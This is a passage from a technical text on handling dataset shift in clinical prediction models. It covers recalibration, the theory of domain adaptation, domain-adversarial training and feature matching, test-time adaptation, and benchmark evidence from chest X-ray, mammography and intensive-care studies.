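The prevalence correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a is the logarithm of the odds multiplier, which is −3.76 in the pneumonia example. If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can estimate a alone, which takes fewer labels than estimating both.

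Recalibration can make predicted risks match observed ones and put alarm thresholds back in the right place. As long as b is positive, it leaves the patients in the same order, so it cannot change the AUC. No recalibration of this kind could raise the Duke mammogram model's AUC of 0.63 at Emory. (Recalibrating each scanner separately can change the order of patients from different scanners, but not of those from the same one.)

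*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites revealed a shift that required a new threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each device takes many confirmed cancers. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds using 22,673 Swiss mammograms, but these included only 130 cancers across three devices. With about 43 cancers per device, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

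Small hospitals may not have enough patients to recalibrate reliably. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) studied a model that predicts death or unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The model was in use at a large city hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in mostly rural areas.

| | City hospital | First rural hospital | Second rural hospital |
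|---|---|---|---|
| Cases required by sample-size guidelines | 14,244 | 16,461 | 15,299 |
| Cases available | 42,303 | 3,187 | 905 |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Recalibrating with local data brought the predictions at the rural hospitals closer to the observed risks, but the results varied more than they did with the city hospital's calibration. Pooling all three hospitals' data hardly helped, because the city hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the cases. At the second rural hospital, the model's AUC was barely better than guessing, and even perfect calibration would leave it at 0.56.

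Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks using intensive-care records from across the US. They measured how far the calibration line's intercept and slope were from their ideal values of 0 and 1. In one group of north-eastern hospitals, local recalibration cut this distance from 0.90 to 0.21, even though the group had fewer cases than the guidelines require. Local recalibration increased the distance from 0.20 to 0.77 in a southern group that also had too few cases. Adding synthetic patients there reduced the distance to 0.39 at best, which was still worse than keeping the main hospital's calibration.

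The southern group's predictions were already close to the observed risks, so local recalibration could improve them only slightly, and it added noise. A small hospital should therefore compare the old and new calibrations on later patients before switching, and keep the old one if the new one is no better.

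## Domain adaptation and training for invariance

Recalibration rescales a model's scores but does not change its features. If a new scanner changes the images so much that the model ranks patients badly, the model or its inputs have to change. Domain adaptation trains or adjusts a model with target data, usually unlabelled, so that it works in the target domain. Domain generalisation trains a model on several domains, without target data, in the hope that the model will also work in a domain it has never seen. Many methods of both kinds aim for invariance, meaning that the model's features or scores have the same distribution in every domain.

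### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that explains why invariance might help. For models that give yes-or-no answers,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the domains + joint error

The distance depends on the type of model, such as linear classifiers. Any two models of that type disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. The joint error is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single model of that type can reach.

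Suppose the rate at which any two models in the class disagree differs by at most 15 percentage points between source and target, and the best joint model gets 2% of source cases and 3% of target cases wrong. A model in the class with a source error of 6% then has a target error of at most 6% + 15% + (2% + 3%) = 26%.

The proof compares the model with the best joint model. When the model gets a target case wrong, either the joint model is wrong too or the two disagree. The model's target error is therefore at most the joint model's target error plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the distance. When they disagree on a source case, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

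Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the distance. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related distance can be calculated from the accuracy of a domain classifier, which tells source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of source and target inputs, half the distance is 2a − 1. This is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.5 at 75%. It is nearly 1 when accuracy is near 100%, as it was for the network that recognised hospitals from X-rays, and the bound then allows any error.

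Distances between real datasets are often large. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) measured them between collections of phone-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Half the distance averaged 0.81, so the bound would allow an error of 81% or more even for a model that made no mistakes on the source. Models trained in the ordinary way had an error of about 32% on collections they had not seen.

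Estimating the distance from samples adds another term to the bound:

4 × √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and d measures how flexible the model class is (for a linear classifier, the number of features plus one). With d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the term is 5.6, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 60 million examples from each domain.

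The bound is therefore a poor guarantee, but it separates the terms that adaptation can control from the one it cannot. Training reduces the source error, and matching the features of the two domains reduces the distance. The joint error includes an error on target labels, so we cannot estimate it from unlabelled data. In the earlier example where every cat becomes a dog overnight, the distance is zero with or without the swap. The joint error could be zero without the swap, but it becomes 100% after it because every model's source and target errors then add up to 100%.

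A few target labels reduce this dependence on the unknown. Ben-David and colleagues also study training that minimises α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (½ × distance + joint error). In the example above, this limit is 20 points with α = 0 and 10 points with α = 0.5. A higher α relies more on the few target labels, so the estimate becomes noisier. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, intermediate values of α did better than training on the source alone, on the target alone, or on both with all examples weighted equally.

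### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training reduces the distance by removing whatever a domain classifier could use. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label classifier predicts the diagnosis from those numbers, and a domain classifier predicts from the same numbers whether the image came from the source or the target. Each round of training has four steps:

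1. The team draws a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images, and runs both through the feature extractor.
2. The label classifier predicts diagnoses for the source images, and the team adjusts it to reduce its loss.
3. The domain classifier predicts where every image came from, and the team adjusts it to reduce its own loss.
4. The team adjusts the feature extractor so that the label loss falls and the domain classifier's loss rises.

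The feature extractor therefore minimises

label loss on source images − μ × domain loss on all images

where μ sets how much invariance counts. With μ = 0 this is ordinary training. Many implementations combine the steps with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the correction signal by −μ on its way back to the feature extractor.

Suppose a corner marker is brighter in one hospital's images than in another's. The domain classifier learns to use this difference in step 3, and step 4 then weakens the marker's influence on the features. Training continues until the domain classifier is right about half the time. A classifier that is too weak or badly trained can also be right only half the time, so the team should freeze the features and train a new, stronger classifier on them. If the new classifier can still separate the domains, the features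 do not match.

### Matching statistics, normalising images and adapting at test time

A simpler way to match features is to penalise differences in their summary statistics. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches averages and covariances. One version adds this penalty to the label loss:

‖m_s − m_t‖² + ‖C_s − C_t‖²

Here m is the list of feature means in each domain, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy, the measure from two-sample testing, can serve as a penalty in the same way. Neither penalty needs a second network trained against the first, so training is usually more stable. But CORAL matches only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences between domains. For example, a feature that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has the same mean and variance as one that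 follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but a domain classifier could easily tell the two apart.

A team with no target data can apply these penalties between its source domains, hoping that features that look alike at three hospitals will also look alike at a fourth. Other domain generalisation methods compare losses instead of features. GroupDRO gives the most weight to the domain with the highest loss, and VREx penalises differences in loss between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

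Normalisation changes images before the model receives them. A simple colour correction multiplies the red, green and blue values of a photograph so that all three have the same average. If the averages are 150, 100 and 50, multiplying red by two-thirds and blue by two makes them all 100. Stain normalisation estimates the colours of the dyes on a tissue slide and shifts them towards those of a reference slide. Both methods work without labels or retraining, and a person can inspect the result. But they correct only the differences their designers had in mind, and they can remove colour that helps with diagnosis.

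Test-time adaptation adjusts the model after deployment. Many networks contain layers that subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation, using values recorded during training. The simplest method replaces those values with ones computed from a recent batch of target images. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, this can cancel the change. Another method updates some of the network's parameters to make its predictions on new images more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but otherwise it reinforces the mistakes.

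Recentring also goes wrong when the mix of patients changes. Suppose one feature averages 2 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the source patients are sick, so the overall average is 1, and the model flags everyone above it. This catches 84% of sick patients and flags 16% of healthy ones. At a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, the overall average is 0.2. A recentred model flags everyone above 0.2, so it catches 96% of sick patients but also flags 42% of healthy ones. The images of sick and healthy patients have not changed, so the unadjusted model would have kept its false-alarm rate of 16%.

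### How matching features can do harm

Any method that matches features exactly forces errors in at least one domain when prevalence differs. Suppose 50% of source patients and 10% of target patients are sick, and training has made the features identically distributed in the two domains. A classifier that uses only those features must flag the same share q of patients as sick in both. Its error rate is then at least the difference between q and 50% in the source domain, and between q and 10% in the target domain.

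| Share flagged in both domains | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The source and target errors add up to at least 40%, however good the network is. Training uses source labels, so it will keep the source error low, and the target error will make up the rest. A model with a source error of 5% has to flag at least 45% of patients, so its target error is at least 35%. Without the matching, a model might have reached an error of 5% in both domains on the same images.

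Matching has reduced the distance term in the bound to zero but raised the joint error to at least 40%. To make the domains match, the feature extractor must give many healthy target patients the features of sick source patients. The team would see a low source error and a domain classifier at 50%, so the adaptation would look as if it had worked.

The lowest possible total of the source and target error rates equals the difference in prevalence. That difference is 33 percentage points for pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH. It is 100 points for the early COVID-19 collections, where one was all infected and the other all uninfected, so a model with perfectly matched features could do no better than guessing. A team that can estimate the target prevalence can first weight the source classes to match it, but a wrong estimate leaves part of the difference in place.

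Discarding information because it varies between settings does not always help either. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) predicted survival in intensive care from laboratory tests. Which tests doctors order, and when, reflects how ill they think the patient is, but ordering habits change at weekends. The researchers trained models on weekday patients, tested them on weekend patients, and compared them with models trained on weekend patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of risks, models that ignored the timing of tests and which tests were missing lost 0.015 to 0.016, while models that used this information lost 0.011 to 0.020. These differences are within the margin of error, so the study shows no benefit from discarding the information but does not establish harm.

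### What the benchmarks found

Ordinary training has been hard to beat in large comparisons. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) summarises two of them. DomainBed tested 15 methods on seven image datasets and found that none was consistently and significantly better than ordinary training. The original *WILDS* study tested CORAL and IRM, and neither beat ordinary training on any of its seven datasets. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from a new hospital, both were more than 10 points less accurate than ordinary training. Neither method used unlabelled target images there, so those results concern generalisation, not adaptation.

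DomainBed also showed that results depend heavily on how researchers choose a method's settings and stopping point. A team can choose them using held-out examples from the training domains, or by holding out each training domain in turn, as in leave-one-site-out testing. Some earlier studies had used labelled examples from the test domain, which a team without target labels doesn't have. On handwritten digits coloured so that colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test, most of the reported gains disappeared once researchers stopped using test-domain data to choose models.

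Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with seven other methods on chest X-rays. They trained on two American collections, used held-out American images to choose settings, and tested on PadChest, a Spanish collection. The table gives AUCs for some of the methods.

| Training method | Pneumonia | Average of eight findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| CORAL | 0.756 | 0.855 |
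| GroupDRO | 0.725 | 0.856 |
| VREx | 0.719 | 0.846 |
| IRM | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| MLDG (rehearses changes of domain during training) | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| Ordinary training on PadChest itself | 0.841 | 0.894 |

CORAL recovered 0.038 of the 0.123 lost on pneumonia, which is less than the standard deviation of ordinary training's score over five repeats (0.053). No method beat ordinary training on the average of eight findings. In predicting deaths in intensive care, a model trained in other US regions did as well in the South as one trained there (0.879 against 0.852), so there was no loss to recover. Strengthening the invariance penalty on those data only made the predictions worse.

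The same study tested an extreme shortcut by adding to the intensive-care records an artificial input that matched the true outcome 80% to 100% of the time in the training regions but only 10% of the time in the test region. The AUC of ordinary training fell to 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best alternative reached 0.400. When the researchers chose settings and stopping points using a separate group of patients for whom the input matched the outcome half the time, the AUC rose to 0.678 for ordinary training and 0.733 for IRM. The choice of validation data made far more difference than the training method, though even 0.733 is well below the 0.879 that ordinary training reached without the artificial input.

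More recent methods show larger gains on some tasks. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods and chose all settings using source data. One of the eight, JAT, uses adversarial training with gradient reversal.

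| Task (accuracy) | Ordinary training | JAT | Best of the eight | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in an unseen kitchen | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment in a new dataset | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

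(The action results use video and sound.)

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which describes the sentiment results well but understates the gains of 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults. A team could not count on gains this large, because the best method changes from task to task. MBCD did best on these kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. JAT beat ordinary training on all four tasks, by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Even the best method left more than 20 points to gain on two of the tasks.

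In the phone-sensor study of 410,400 training runs, Napoli and Borin tested 12 alternatives to the ordinary training objective. None was significantly better on its own, either on new collections or when the phone was on a different part of the body. Combining a new objective with a change to the network raised accuracy by up to 2.9 points on new collections. On new body positions, the best combination also included pretraining and gained 4.9 points. These gains come from the best of 260 combinations, ranked by target accuracy, so a team choosing a combination in advance should expect smaller ones.

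They also measured what a team loses by not having target labels when choosing which saved version of a network to keep. For the leading combinations of all three kinds of change, versions chosen with source data beat ordinary training by 2.3 points when tested on new collections, while the versions that did best on the target beat it by 4.3. On new positions, the gains were 2.0 and 7.6 points. Choosing with source data therefore achieved 53% of the possible gain on new collections and 26% on new positions. The possible gain is somewhat inflated, because the highest of about 100 scores from one run is partly due to luck.

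Evidence from hospitals is similar. Jeanselme and colleagues cite one study in which several leading methods failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals, and another in which neither domain generalisation nor domain adaptation helped a model trained on earlier years perform better on later ones.

### Where adaptation helped

Training for invariance helped a pneumonia model when its developers knew which variable to target. They targeted the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Portable machines take front-to-back images, usually of sicker patients. In the Stanford collection used for training, though, pneumonia was more common in back-to-front images (3.9% against 2.1%), so relying on the view would probably cause errors on images from elsewhere.

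Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the view from the model's pneumonia score alone. They trained the adversary on all the data with the pneumonia model fixed, then updated the pneumonia model on one batch so that it still predicted pneumonia but made the adversary's predictions worse. They repeated these two steps until the adversary did no better than guessing. The method used no images from the target, the MIMIC collection from Boston. The table compares the method's AUC with those of other ways of handling the view.

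| Method | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Discarding images until pneumonia is equally common in both views | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Sampling images by weight to break the link | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training gained 0.036 in Boston and lost 0.044 at Stanford, so it would have been the wrong choice for a model meant only for Stanford. Discarding images removed 35% of the training data, which probably explains much of that method's poor result. Making the scores independent of the view could do only limited harm here, because pneumonia rates in the two views differ by 1.8 percentage points. The evidence comes from one outside collection and three training runs per method, and the Stanford test set had only 100 X-rays with pneumonia.

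Researchers can also use the adversary to check a finished model. Janizek and colleagues found that an adversary could predict the X-ray view from the ordinary model's pneumonia score but could not predict the patient's sex, so the score depended on the view and not on sex. The images alone could not have shown this, because a network could identify sex from them almost perfectly (AUC 0.9997). The check works only for differences that researchers have already noticed and recorded for each image.

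The effect of colour correction on an eye-disease model is harder to judge. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) trained a network on 4,217 photographs of the retina. It detected all 165 cases of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in its internal test. It detected none of the 457 cases from another collection, and never gave retinopathy a probability above 17% in those images. They attribute this to a different colour cast and milder disease in the new images.

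After they corrected the colours and averaged the network's predictions over six altered views of each photograph, the network found 39.6% of the retinopathy cases. They credit the colour correction with part of the recovery, but the averaging may account for most of it. With averaging alone, overall accuracy on the outside images was 87.25%, and adding the colour correction raised it only to 87.41%, a difference of about six photographs. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.715 to 0.719 when averaged over the four classes. If the correction alone had enabled the network to find many more retinopathy cases, that average should have risen much more.

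The correction slightly reduced performance on the original images, so the researchers applied it only to the outside images. Because they chose the correction after seeing the failure, they treat the uncorrected result as the main one. A fair test would apply the same correction to another collection.

The corrected model's AUC for retinopathy was 0.988 on the outside images, but some of that may reflect differences between image collections rather than signs of disease. All the outside images with retinopathy came from one collection, and all those without it came from another. The high AUC might suggest that a lower threshold would find most of the missed cases, but a hospital would need images with and without retinopathy from the same cameras before it could trust a new threshold.

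### Matching the method to the shift

For both the pneumonia result and the pathology models fine-tuned against stain and scanner differences, the developers knew which difference they wanted the model to ignore. When a team doesn't know which difference the model should ignore, it should compare any adaptation method with ordinary training on a small labelled target sample, because a model can have low source error and matched features but still be useless on target data.

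| Method | Shift it addresses | Data it needs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Changed appearance with similar prevalence | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | The domain classifier is at 50%, but labelled target cases show many errors |
| Matching averages and covariances | The same, when simple statistics capture the change | The same | A new domain classifier still separates the features |
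| Adversary for a named variable | A known shortcut, such as X-ray view | Labelled source data with the variable recorded | Source AUC falls and outside AUC does not rise |
| Equalising losses or classifiers across domains (GroupDRO, VREx, IRM) | A shortcut whose reliability varies between source domains | Several labelled source domains | No gain over ordinary training on a held-out domain |
| Colour or stain normalisation | A known change in colour, staining or brightness | A reference image or reference values | Accuracy falls on source images, or the outside errors remain |
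| Updating feature averages at test time | Changed appearance after deployment, with a stable mix of patients | Batches of unlabelled target data | The same image gets a different answer when the rest of its batch changes |
| Updating parameters for confidence at test time | Mild changes that leave most predictions right | Unlabelled target data | Confidence rises while accuracy on labelled cases falls, or one class takes over |
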